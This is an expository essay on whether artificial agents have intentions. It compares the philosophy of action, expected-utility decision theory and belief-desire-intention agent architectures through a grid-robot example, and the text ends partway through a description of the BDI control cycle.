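# Do artificial agents have intentions? Rational-agent models, belief-desire-intention architectures and reinforcement learning compared

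## What counts as acting for a goal

An artificial agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions. Three research traditions use the word "agent" for different things. In economics and game theory, an agent is a chooser who assigns numbers to outcomes and picks the option with the highest expected number. Programmers who follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model write agents that store separately what the program takes to be true, its goals, and what it has committed to doing. Logicians have developed formal logics of intention to accompany these agents. Reinforcement learning produces agents by training. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system's behaviour to increase future reward.

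Researchers describe all three kinds of agent in terms taken from human life, saying that they have goals, plan and intend. Whether this is literally true depends on what it takes to have a goal or an intention, and most theories of that come from philosophers who had people in mind. According to Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, starting from human intentional action makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency. Still, the vocabulary comes from the human theories, and they are fairly exact.

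### Behaviour, function and action

The function of a heart is to pump blood. That is the effect hearts are there to produce, and doctors judge a heart healthy or faulty by how well it does this. A person who crosses a room to open a window has an aim, which a heart does not. She walks around a chair in her way, stops if she sees that the window is already open, and can say why she is walking. Her walking and the heartbeat are both behaviour, but her walking is also action, because she directs it at a goal. A goal is the state of affairs that behaviour aims to bring about, here an open window. Philosophers disagree on whether something inside her must represent the open window for it to count as her goal.

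A thermostat is a borderline case. It has a function, which its maker gave it, and it also responds to its surroundings, closing a switch to turn on the heating when the room cools. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people may treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires whenever this predicts what it will do. He called this the intentional stance, and it works on thermostats. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett gives the resulting explanation, that the thermostat closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was too cold and wanted it warmer. Bennett replies with a condition he calls unity. An animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. In each case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. Talk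 of wanting is useful there because nothing else groups the cases together. In a thermostat, one mechanism closes the switch every time, so describing that mechanism is enough to group the cases.

Much behaviour falls between the thermostat and the woman at the window. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider walking across a table. The spider controls its own legs, and their movements serve to take it from one place to another. The entry distinguishes at least four levels, from lowest to highest: involuntary behaviour, goal-directed activity like the spider's, intentional action, and the autonomous action of self-conscious agents. Minimal agency is the least a system needs in order to act rather than merely behave or perform a function. Philosophers disagree about where that line falls.

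### The standard theory of action

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. The most widely held answer, which goes back to a 1963 essay by Donald Davidson, is a cause of the right kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* interprets Davidson as saying that to explain an action is to cite a "primary reason", which pairs a desire for some end with a belief that the action would serve it. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson added that this desire and belief also cause the trip.

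Davidson held that only causation can separate the reason a person acted on from a reason he merely had. Suppose Larry went to Gus for a haircut, but also wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed that Gus sold it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make the trip sensible from Larry's point of view, but he went only because he wanted the haircut. Some opponents reply that counterfactuals can separate the two kinds of reason, such as whether Larry would have gone if Gus had stopped cutting hair, and deny that these counterfactuals depend on causes. Most philosophers of action have sided with Davidson.

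According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if and only if the right mental states cause it in the right way. "Intentional" here always means intentional under some description. Suppose someone flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. For Davidson, this is one event with several descriptions, and the person acts intentionally only under the first two.

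The phrase "in the right way" is needed because a desire and a belief can cause the very movement that would satisfy the desire without the agent acting. In Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip, but he has not acted. Philosophers have proposed several extra conditions to exclude such cases. Alfred Mele requires the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require sensitivity: a climber who was really letting go would move his hands differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, and this one would not. Frankfurt asks whether the agent is guiding the movement as it happens, rather than what came before it. None of these proposals has won general agreement, but the sensitivity and guidance proposals both imply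 that finding a belief-like state and a desire-like state among a movement's causes is not enough, because the movement must also keep responding to those states.

Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to have a belief or desire. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists who require representations, which are internal states that stand for something, can be wrong about it, and affect behaviour because of what they stand for. Dennett requires only that attributing beliefs and desires to something successfully predicts its behaviour. Davidson was stricter than both, since he thought that only creatures with a language have beliefs and desires.

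### Direction of fit

If an action needs both a belief and a desire, we need a way to tell them apart. The usual one comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose 1957 book *Intention* founded the modern study of intention. Michael Thompson retells her example in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list, whereas the shopper corrects the basket. Beliefs ought to fit the world, like the detective's list, whereas the world has to change to fit desires, as the basket does to fit the shopper's list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

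Michael Smith restated direction of fit as a claim about how beliefs and desires function. A belief that it is dry outside tends to disappear when the person perceives what seems to be rain, while a desire that it be dry tends to persist and dispose the person to act on it. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that this does not work as a definition. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes the road is dry, because she takes the appearance to be an illusion. The perception would remove her belief only if she believed the perception was accurate, so the definition of belief is circular. Some desires don't fit the definition either, since a fair-weather fan really wants her team to win but stops wanting it once the team starts losing.

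These objections count against direction of fit as an analysis of belief and desire, but they count less against it as a rough guide to systems whose parts we can inspect. In such a system, we can look for a record that sensor readings overwrite and a setting that they leave unchanged. More important here, Sobel and Copp point out that some states, including intention, fit neither the pattern for belief nor the pattern for desire. For example, a new desire not to visit Paris tends to displace an intention to go there.

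### Why Bratman adds intention

Davidson's 1963 theory did not treat intention as a state of mind. Saying that Larry went with the intention of getting a haircut was just another way of citing his desire and his belief. The theory has trouble with cases like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), where someone intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. She already has the intention, though there is no action yet for her desire and belief to explain. Davidson came to accept this, and in 1978 he identified intending with an all-out judgement that the action is desirable.

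Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, thought this was still wrong. People often settle on one of two options they know are equally good, so intending to do something cannot be the same as judging it the better option. It also cannot be the same as judging that an option is no worse than the others, because then a person could intend to do both without being irrational, even while knowing she can do only one.

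In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks why people form intentions for the future when they could decide as each moment arrives. One reason he gives is that deliberation takes time and other resources, so it helps to do some of it early. The other is that people need to coordinate with their own later selves as much as with each other. He uses the example of an intention to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening to illustrate three roles that intentions play.

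An agent that intends an outcome needs means-end reasoning to work out which actions would bring it about. Once Bratman has decided on the flight, for example, he has to find a way from the hotel to the airport, or his plan will eventually fail.

An intention also rules out options that conflict with it. A traveler could take an afternoon limousine to the airport, but if he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, he excludes the limousine before weighing his other options. He then chooses between the cab and the bus based on his ordinary preferences about speed, convenience and cost. Desires do not exclude one another in this way. Bratman (1984) observes in *Two Faces of Intention* that a person can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, even if she knows she cannot do both. She would be making a mistake, though, if she intended both.

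An intention also resists reconsideration. An agent has to reconsider if she comes to believe that she cannot do what she intends, since it would then be irrational to intend it. Less serious news need not make her reconsider. Suppose she has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and discovers at the door that the tickets cost more than she thought, or hears of a string quartet she could go to instead. She might well switch if she reconsidered. But reconsidering takes time and can unsettle other plans she has made around the evening, and Bratman thinks she does better not to reconsider when these drawbacks outweigh the gain from switching. Usually she will not even ask herself whether to reconsider. She will follow a habit, which is reasonable if it serves her well over the long run. So she may reasonably act on an intention that she would just as reasonably have dropped had she stopped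 to think, and this is the best evidence that intention adds something to belief and desire.

The defence is pragmatic. It rests on the time and effort that deliberation takes and on the need to coordinate, so a machine with computing time to spare and nobody to coordinate with would have much less use for intentions. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman again describes plans as posing problems, filtering solutions and guiding action, and he asks whether a planner who reflected on the norms of consistency and stability would still endorse them. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny doubt that such norms exist. In their view, the supposed requirements on intentions reduce to ordinary reasons for action.

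A more recent challenge comes from reinforcement learning. The conference abstract *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) treats planning as the simulation of possible action sequences in a model of the environment.

If that is right, an agent compares means and ends together, without first having to end deliberation by forming an intention. The objection applies mainly to the order of events in Bratman's account, and less to his claim that intentions resist reconsideration.

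### Three senses of "intention"

The state Bratman describes is an intention for the future. Anscombe distinguished this from two other ordinary uses of the word. One is the intention with which someone acts, as when a man works a pump handle with the intention of filling the cistern. The other describes the action itself, as when we say that the man is pumping intentionally.

The three do not always occur together. The reviewer with the unopened book has an intention for the future but has done nothing yet. Someone who doodles for no particular reason acts intentionally but has no further intention. If the man at the pump learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping because he wants his wages, many would say that he poisons the household intentionally, although he never intended their deaths.

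Bratman describes someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and aiming at a target in each. The player knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but each shot is hard and trying both improves his chances of hitting one. He hits target 1 through skill, as he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. If this means he intended to hit target 1, then by symmetry he also intended to hit target 2, and he held two intentions that he knew were incompatible. Yet his strategy is sensible. Bratman concludes that acting intentionally requires intending something, but not always the thing one does. His critics reply that this multiplies intention-like states, or that rational people may sometimes hold inconsistent intentions.

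When comparing machines, it is safest to reserve the unqualified word "intention" for a state that commits the system to an action or outcome, guides its later reasoning and resists reconsideration. A system could act with a purpose without having intentions in this sense.

### Five tests

Between them these theories yield five tests for an artificial system.

1. Tracking: it has internal states that track how the world is.
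2. Target: it has separate states that set targets for the world to meet.
3. Dependence: its action changes when either kind of state changes and the other stays the same.
4. Commitment: once it has settled on a course, it holds to that course over time and reasons from it.
5. Ownership: the goal is the system's own, and not merely its maker's or an observer's.

| Theory | Tracking | Target | Dependence | Commitment | Ownership |
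|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: predictive success | in behaviour only | in behaviour only | in behaviour only | no | no |
| Davidson: belief and desire as causes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bratman: intentions as plans | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Frankfurt and Velleman: full human agency | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Barandiaran and colleagues: minimal agency | no | no | no | no | yes |

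Ownership means different things in the last two rows. For Frankfurt and David Velleman, it concerns whether the agent endorses its own motives. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues look instead for a living system that keeps itself going. In 2009 they held that a bacterium meets this condition and that no existing machine did. Anscombe's own theory does not fit the table. She asks whether the question "Why?" applies to what someone is doing, and whether the person knows what she is doing without observing herself. A system might pass all five tests without that knowledge.

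### A robot and two holes

Suppose a robot moves on a grid, one square at a time, north, south, east or west. Hole A is two steps to the west and is worth 6. Hole B is four steps to the east and is worth 10. A run ends when the robot reaches either hole. B is worth more, but A yields 3 per step against B's 2.5, so neither choice is plainly a mistake. The robot goes east.

An observer sees only four movements. To pass the tracking test, the robot needs an internal state that records the position of hole B and would change if someone moved the hole. To pass the target test, it needs something separate from that state that marks B as the place to reach. An experimenter can check dependence by changing one thing at a time. If B is moved two squares north and the robot registers the move, its path should bend. If B is then put back and the value the robot assigns to it is cut from 10 to 3, the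 robot should turn west towards A. A robot with a fixed instruction to roll four squares east would reach B if nothing changed, but it would fail both checks.

The climber's problem can also arise here if the robot selects B, the calculation overheats its processor, and the heat trips a motor that happens to roll the robot four squares east to B. The selection causes the arrival, but nothing steers the robot there, and on the standard theory it does not reach B intentionally.

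Commitment is harder to observe. After two steps east, the robot is two steps from B and four from A, so even a robot that reconsidered its choice on every square would continue to B. The two designs behave differently only if something changes on the way. If a third hole, slightly better than B, opens nearby, the robot that reconsiders on every square turns towards it at once, while the committed robot continues to B because it does not reconsider for so small a gain.

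A designer chose the 6 and the 10. This does not settle whether any of the goals belong to the agent, since people do not choose their own hunger either, but one could still reply that the only goals in the example are the designer's.

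## Rational agents in economics and game theory: goals as utilities, beliefs as probabilities

In the grid example, the robot's designer chose 6 for hole A and 10 for hole B. Economists usually start instead from an agent's preferences and ask whether any assignment of numbers to outcomes would account for them. If the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected number, the assignment is a utility function, and it plays the role that goals play in everyday explanations of behaviour.

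### Utilities from preferences

In *Decision Theory*, Buchak traces the idea of expected value to Blaise Pascal, who was working out how gamblers should split the stakes of an unfinished game. Pascal multiplied each possible payment by its probability and added up the results. On this rule an even chance of $50 or $150 is worth $100, yet most people would rather have the $100. Daniel Bernoulli suggested in 1738 that people should maximise expected satisfaction instead, since each extra dollar brings less satisfaction than the last. But people cannot measure their satisfaction exactly by introspection, so it was unclear how anyone could apply his rule.

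In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way round this problem. They considered an agent who compares lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a known probability for each. They placed four conditions, or axioms, on the agent's preferences:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
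2. Transitivity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
3. Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, there is some gamble between L and N that it finds exactly as good as M.
4. Independence: if it prefers L to M, it also prefers a gamble between L and N to a gamble between M and N with the same odds. For example, a robot that prefers hole B to hole A also prefers a coin toss between B and nothing to a coin toss between A and nothing.

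Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery L that gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The continuity axiom is the basis for the utility numbers. We can assign 0 to ending up with nothing and 10 to reaching hole B. We can then offer the robot a choice between hole A for certain and a gamble between B and nothing, and raise the chance of B until the robot is indifferent. If that happens when the chance is 0.6, hole A has a utility of 6. The utilities of A and B therefore describe which gambles the robot would take.

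The 0 and the 10 were arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the preferences unchanged. If we double the robot's utilities and add 5, the "nothing" outcome is worth 5, A is worth 17 and B is worth 25. The step from "nothing" to A is still six tenths of the step from "nothing" to B. The preferences determine only comparisons of this kind.

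Suppose that holes sometimes close before the robot gets there. The probability that a hole is still open when the robot arrives is 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, which is further away. A robot that arrives too late gets nothing. The expected utility is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for going to A and 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 for going to B, so the robot heads for B. It would go to A instead if B's chance of staying open fell below 0.54, or if B's utility fell below about 7.7. Either change alone would be enough, as the dependence test requires.

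This calculation leaves out the longer trip to B. If time matters, the designer has to include it in the outcomes. A designer who cared about value per step could assign a utility of 3 to "A after two steps" and 2.5 to "B after four steps". The expected utilities would then be 2.7 and 1.75, and the robot would go to A.

### Probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent knows the probability of each outcome. In most real choices these probabilities are unknown, and in 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cover such cases. His example is a cook who has broken five eggs into an omelette and must decide whether to add a sixth that may be rotten. Savage separated the possible states of the world (the egg is good, or it is rotten) from the outcomes the cook cares about (a six-egg omelette, or no omelette). He defined an act as a function that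 assigns an outcome to each state.

The robot's choice fits the same scheme. If the two holes close independently of each other, there are four states:

| | Both stay open (0.63) | Only A stays open (0.27) | Only B stays open (0.07) | Both close (0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Multiplying each utility by the probability of its state and adding along the rows again gives 5.4 and 7.0, but the probabilities now come from the agent's preferences. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, they determine exactly one probability function and a utility function with the same freedom of scale as before. The agent prefers the act with the highest expected utility, calculated from these two functions.

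Frank Ramsey explained in 1926 how choices can reveal a probability. Suppose someone wants a prize and doesn't care in itself whether a coin lands heads or tails. If she would rather receive the prize on heads than on tails, she must think heads more likely. If she is indifferent, she must think them equally likely. We can find the robot's probability that hole B stays open in a similar way, by offering it a choice between a prize if B stays open and the same prize if a random draw from an urn produces a winning ball. If the robot is indifferent when seven of the ten balls in the urn win, its probability is 0.7. We don't need to know how much the robot values the prize, only that it does value it.

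Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every possible function from states to outcomes, including an act that puts the robot in hole B in a state where B has closed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some philosophers regard these nonsensical acts as the main problem with his result. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later gave a theory that assigns both probabilities and utilities to propositions, but in his theory preferences determine these numbers less precisely than in Savage's.

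### Strategies and intentions

Game theory applies the same model to situations where the outcome also depends on what other agents choose. Suppose a rival robot chooses a hole first, our robot sees its choice, and each hole has room for only one robot. Our robot has two replies to each of the rival's two choices, which makes four strategies: always go to A, always go to B, follow the rival, or go to the hole the rival leaves free. The last strategy is the best. Game theorists describe a strategy as a complete contingent plan because it gives an action for every situation where the player might have to move, including situations that never arise.

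Bratman's plans, like the one to fly home on Sunday, leave the means to be worked out later, whereas a strategy in game theory specifies a move for every situation. A strategy also involves no commitment. If one player fixes every move in advance and another calculates each move when the time comes, game theorists count them as playing the same strategy as long as they would make the same moves in every situation.

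Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory and Savage's both use probabilities in place of beliefs and utilities in place of desires, but neither has a separate term for intention. Davidson used the same pair, belief and desire, in 1963. In these theories, the robot has settled on hole B only in the sense that B currently has the highest expected utility, so it behaves like the robot that reconsiders on every square. An economist can keep the robot on course by adding a penalty for changing direction, and some theorists have added intentions to games to help players coordinate, but neither addition is part of the standard model.

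### Dennett and List on what makes an agent

A system that fits the expected-utility model could be an agent even if it has no intentions in Bratman's sense. The best argument for this starts from how we learn what other people believe and want. We cannot observe beliefs and desires, so we infer them from what people do and say, assuming that their actions make sense given those beliefs and desires. Davidson called this process radical interpretation. Lewis stated the assumption more exactly, as the claim that rational agents act to maximise expected utility given their beliefs and desires. Buchak reports that Lewis thought this was close to being true by definition. If he was right, a system that fits the model has everything it needs to be a rational agent.

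People do not satisfy the axioms perfectly. Someone who usually takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% may leave it at home one day when she is almost sure it will rain. Buchak proposes looking at her preferences as a whole, finding the nearest set that satisfies the axioms, and reading her beliefs and desires from that set. We then say that she minds getting wet more than carrying an umbrella, and that she made one mistake. A person would be unintelligible only if no consistent set of preferences were close to her own.

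Dennett's intentional stance is a looser version of the same idea, because it requires only that attributing beliefs and desires make a system "usefully and voluminously predictable". Dennett answers critics who say a computer is only a mechanism by pointing out that people consist of trillions of cells, each of which is also a mindless mechanism. Humans would therefore not be agents either if mindless parts ruled out agency.

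Dennett's account may still seem to make agency depend too much on the observer. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's method but draws a different conclusion. List argues that if we need to treat a system as an agent to explain it, that is evidence that it is one, just as a driving licence is evidence that its owner can drive. The licence does not give her that ability, and someone could drive without one. He also compares agency to gravity, which physicists believe in because they need it in their explanations. List defines an agent as something that acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires, and he holds that these states are real whether or not anyone finds it useful to mention them.

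List also has a test for whether such a state controls what a system does. In his example, his intention to vote yes in a committee causes his arm to go up because he would not raise it without the intention, and would still raise it with the intention if circumstances were slightly different. The exact state of his neurons is a worse explanation, because many other neural states would also have raised the arm. The same goes for software, which engineers understand through programs rather than by following the current through each chip.

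List does not think that everything we can describe as choosing is an agent. We can say that a chess computer examines the legal moves and chooses the one that scores highest on its objective function, but we can equally describe it as a rule that takes each position on the board to the next, without mentioning choice. He concludes that treating the chess computer or a thermostat as a choice-making agent would be an over-interpretation. If a system were so complex that in practice we could explain it only as an agent that makes choices, he would treat it as he treats people.

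The robot on the grid seems to belong with the chess computer, because a short rule relates its inputs to its movements. But List notes in a footnote that if the rule can only be written using the objective function, we may not have got rid of choice. The robot's rule is "go to the hole with the larger product of probability and utility", and someone who knew only this rule would know what the robot was treating as valuable.

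Another problem with relying on what is practically possible is that a faster computer might let us explain in mechanical terms a system that we could previously explain only as an agent, even though the system itself had not changed. List can accept this, since evidence may change while the facts stay the same. But it means that when we can read a system's code, we can better judge whether it is an agent by looking for states that represent the world and states that set targets than by asking how hard it is to explain. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) builds such states into its definition of agency. It requires an agent to be able to form a model of the world that includes its own place in it, use the model to work out what its possible actions would lead to, and reliably perform the one with the highest expected utility. A robot that calculates 5.4 and 7.0 from a map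 of the grid would come close to meeting this definition.

### Whether utilities are states of mind

Economists disagree about whether a person's utilities describe something in her mind or only summarise her choices. Paul Samuelson's 1938 theory of revealed preference equated what someone prefers with what she would choose. In 2008 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version of this view under the name "mindless economics". They held that choices are the only evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories which imply the same choices are the same theory.

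Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, object that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. Similarly, an economist could use only evidence from choices and still hold that preferences are real mental states that cause those choices. Dietrich and List think she should hold this view of preferences. Scientists accept that electrons exist because their best theories depend on them, and the best theories of economic decisions depend on preferences and beliefs. Unless we have a separate reason to doubt those theories, we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs exist too.

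They support this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who likes large apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium one to be polite. When only the medium and the small apple are left, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. He might be following a rule of politeness, or he might have complicated preferences about taking a medium apple when a larger one is available. Both explanations imply the same choices at dinner, but they suggest different answers if we ask him why, and perhaps different behaviour elsewhere. So there is a fact about his reasons that we can't learn from his choices at the table alone.

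Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, also denies that choice can define preference. In his view, preferences are total subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they rank alternatives by everything the agent takes to matter. In an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, two people with opposite preferences make the same choice. Vincent and Tony both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, whereas Tony likes Vesuvio better but wrongly thinks it is closed. Game theory raises a further difficulty for revealed preference, because it assigns utilities to outcomes that a player never gets to choose between, such as those that depend on a rival's move. By contrast, *What Preferences Really Are* argues that economists do not need an explicit definition of preference at all.

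I find it helpful to picture two robots.

One robot stores the utilities and probabilities and multiplies them before it moves. The other uses a long table, worked out in advance by a designer, that lists the right move for every position and every pair of probabilities. The two robots always make the same moves. A revealed-preference theorist would give both the same utility function, but a mentalist would find utilities only in the first. Nothing inside the second robot marks hole B as worth 10, so an experimenter has no such state to change, and the robot fails the target test. Guala would be more willing to attribute preferences to it. He thinks committees, animals and robots can all have preferences, because he takes preferences to be dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs, whatever mechanism produces them.

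### The triviality objection

If behaviour is all that counts, the model may fit too many things. A rock on the grid maximises utility if we assign 1 to its staying where it is and 0 to everything else. It is even easier to assign the same number to every outcome, so that whatever a thing does is the best it could have done. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), which defines agency as rational, goal-driven behaviour, acknowledges both problems. In its causal models, a constant utility function makes every variable that describes the world count as an agent, and unrestricted utility functions do the same for any variable that describes how the others behave.

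An agent with circular preferences violates the theorems' transitivity condition and so has no utility function, but we can often remove the circle by describing the outcomes differently. Buchak discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to Rome because Rome bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he doesn't want to be a coward. His preferences make sense once we treat staying at home instead of going to Rome as a different outcome from staying at home instead of climbing. But if we may always draw such distinctions, every option appears in only one choice, and no set of choices can be inconsistent.

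Most philosophers therefore restrict the distinctions we may draw. Broome allows two outcomes to count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier requires that the agent actually has a preference between them, and Philip Pettit requires that they differ in some property the agent wants or wants to avoid. Under each rule, an agent can violate the theory again, but none of the rules relies on observed choices alone. Applying Broome's rule requires a standard of what it is reasonable to care about, and it is unclear what that standard would be for a robot. Applying the other two requires information about the agent's internal states.

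Dennett replies instead that the utility function has to be useful for prediction. We can estimate the robot's utilities from a few runs and then predict that it will switch to hole A when B's chance of staying open drops below 0.54, even if we have never seen this happen. The rock's utility function lets us predict only that the rock will stay where it is, which we already knew. Dennett's reply seems better to me.

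It treats fit as a matter of degree and drops the claim that having a utility function is enough for agency. Researchers have tried to capture the degree of fit with numerical measures of goal-directedness.

### One set of choices, several sets of beliefs

Even if a utility function predicts a system's choices well, it may still misdescribe what the system believes. Zynda pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that preferences which fit the expected-utility model also fit models in which degrees of belief break the laws of probability. One such model replaces every probability p with 9p + 1. The robot's degree of belief that A will stay open becomes 9.1 instead of 0.9, and for B it becomes 7.3 instead of 0.7. The model also changes the rule for combining beliefs with utilities, subtracting 1 from each degree of belief before multiplying. A then scores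 8.1 × 6 = 48.6 and B scores 6.3 × 10 = 63. Both scores are nine times the old ones, so the robot makes the same choice here and in every other case.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* contains the reply that the new numbers record the same beliefs on another scale, much as we can give a length in metres or inches, provided that we adjust our formulas to match. But the paper also describes alternatives that are not just changes of scale. A second robot might give hole B only an even chance of staying open, but count every outcome as worth 1.4 times as much if B stays open and 0.6 times as much if B closes. Its expected utility for B is 0.5 × 14 = 7.0. For A it is 0.9 × (0.5 × 8.4 + 0.5 × 3.6) = 5.4. The second robot will always choose as the first one does, but it has different beliefs. If B stays open seven times in ten, only the first robot has the probability right.

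Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, conclude that these theorems cannot establish what degrees of belief and utilities are, or justify the rule that we should maximise expected utility. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, similarly notes that nothing in the theorems guarantees that the probabilities we derive from someone's preferences are her actual degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that the ordinary expected-utility account is usually the best explanation of an agent's preferences. That inference is reasonable for the two robots if we know nothing else about them, since it would be strange to build a robot whose values shift with the state of a hole. But it is still a guess about the mechanism, and examining the inside of the robot could prove it wrong.

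The objection is a minor problem for Dennett, who wants predictions and can use whichever description is most convenient. It is more serious for anyone who thinks, as List does, that beliefs are real states. Representations can be wrong, and the two robots differ in whether theirs are, even though they make all the same choices.

### Money pumps and capable systems

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility because systems that violate the axioms can lose money for no benefit. Suppose a robot prefers hole A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a small fee to swap its ticket for one to a hole it prefers. It starts with a ticket for A. A trader swaps that ticket for C, then C for B, then B for A. The robot has its original ticket back and has paid three fees. Buchak explains that philosophers usually treat this "money pump" as a sign of inconsistency more than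 as a practical danger, because the robot accepts each trade but would reject all three as a package.

The argument shows that anyone who knows a system's preferences can exploit it if those preferences are circular and it accepts every trade it likes without looking ahead, but not that a capable system must have a utility function. A system that looks ahead can refuse the first trade. An apparent circle may also disappear when we describe the outcomes properly, as it did for Maurice. And circular preferences do a system no harm where nobody offers the trades, so it may face little pressure to get rid of them.

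The classical picture also assumes unlimited computation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's as one reason to expect agents to maximise expected utility, but counts this assumption as a serious drawback. A perfect maximiser would have to update all its probabilities exactly and compare a number of possible futures that grows exponentially. Real systems have to take shortcuts, and Bratman thought people need intentions partly because they have limited time to deliberate.

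A system could satisfy every axiom and have almost any goals, since the axioms require only that its preferences be consistent with one another. A robot that valued hole A at 10 and hole B at 6 would be just as consistent as ours. To know which utilities a trained system will have, we would need a theory that predicts them from its training. *Math for AI safety* describes such a theory as an advance still to be made.

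## Belief-desire-intention architectures: goals as commitments

A robot trying to reach a hole on a grid where holes open and close may find that one closes while it is comparing two of them. In the 1980s, researchers in California turned Bratman's theory of intention into a program design for agents whose options can change while they deliberate. The program stores what it has decided to do separately from its beliefs and desires, and uses those decisions to limit what it considers next.

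### From a theory of planning to a program

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, start from a gap between automated planning and decision theory. Planning researchers had written programs that searched for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, but mostly assumed that the world would not change during the search. Decision theorists had explained how to weigh options, but not where the options come from. A rational agent has to both find options and weigh them in limited time.

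The agent in their design stores beliefs, desires and adopted plans, along with a library of recipes listing which actions are useful for which ends. They treat a recipe as a kind of belief, so a robot may know three routes to hole B without having a plan to go there.

Two processes propose new options. A means-end reasoner looks for ways to carry out the agent's existing plans, and an opportunity analyser responds to changes in the agent's surroundings. A compatibility filter then removes any option that conflicts with an adopted plan, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. The filter saves time only if it is much quicker than deliberation, so Bratman and colleagues accept a rough one. It may be "leaky" and let some conflicting options through, or "clogged" and block some compatible ones.

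Adopted plans leave details open, and this affects which options the filter removes. A woman who plans to buy a book need not decide yet how to pay for it. If she then considers spending all her cash at lunch, that is compatible with her plan, because she can buy the book with a card. If she had already decided to pay for the book in cash, the filter would have ruled out spending it all at lunch.

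Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky had already built software with a similar structure, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), at the research institute SRI International. *Planning Agents* names it as the first implemented BDI architecture. Its best-known application diagnosed faults in the space shuttle's thrusters. Mission controllers wrote more than a hundred recipes for it, and the system chose among them as readings came in.

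In 1996 Anand Rao published AgentSpeak, a small language that captures the main features of PRS. A programmer could write a recipe for the robot in one line:

`+!reach(b) : open(b) <- east; east; east; east.`

The part before the colon is the trigger, here a new goal of reaching hole B. The middle part is a condition on the robot's beliefs, and the part after the arrow lists what to do. When the goal arises and the condition holds, the interpreter puts the four moves on a stack, which AgentSpeak programmers call an intention.

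### The control cycle

Payne (2017), in *Beliefs, Desires and Intentions*, builds up the cycle of a BDI agent from a simple loop by repairing one fault at a time. For the robot, the finished cycle runs as follows:

1. Perceive: the camera shows the robot's position and which holes are open.
2. Revise beliefs: a function combines the old beliefs with the new reading. If the store has B as closed and the camera shows it open, the function corrects the store.
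3. Generate options: the robot lists what it could aim for, given its beliefs and its current intentions. Reaching A and reaching B both go on the list, although it cannot do both.
4. Filter: the robot removes options that conflict with its intentions and compares the others. It has no intentions yet, so both holes remain, and B's expected value of 7.0 beats A's 5.4.
5. Adopt an intention: the robot writes "reach B" in the intention store.
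6. Pick a plan: it searches the library for a recipe that leads to B and whose conditions hold now.
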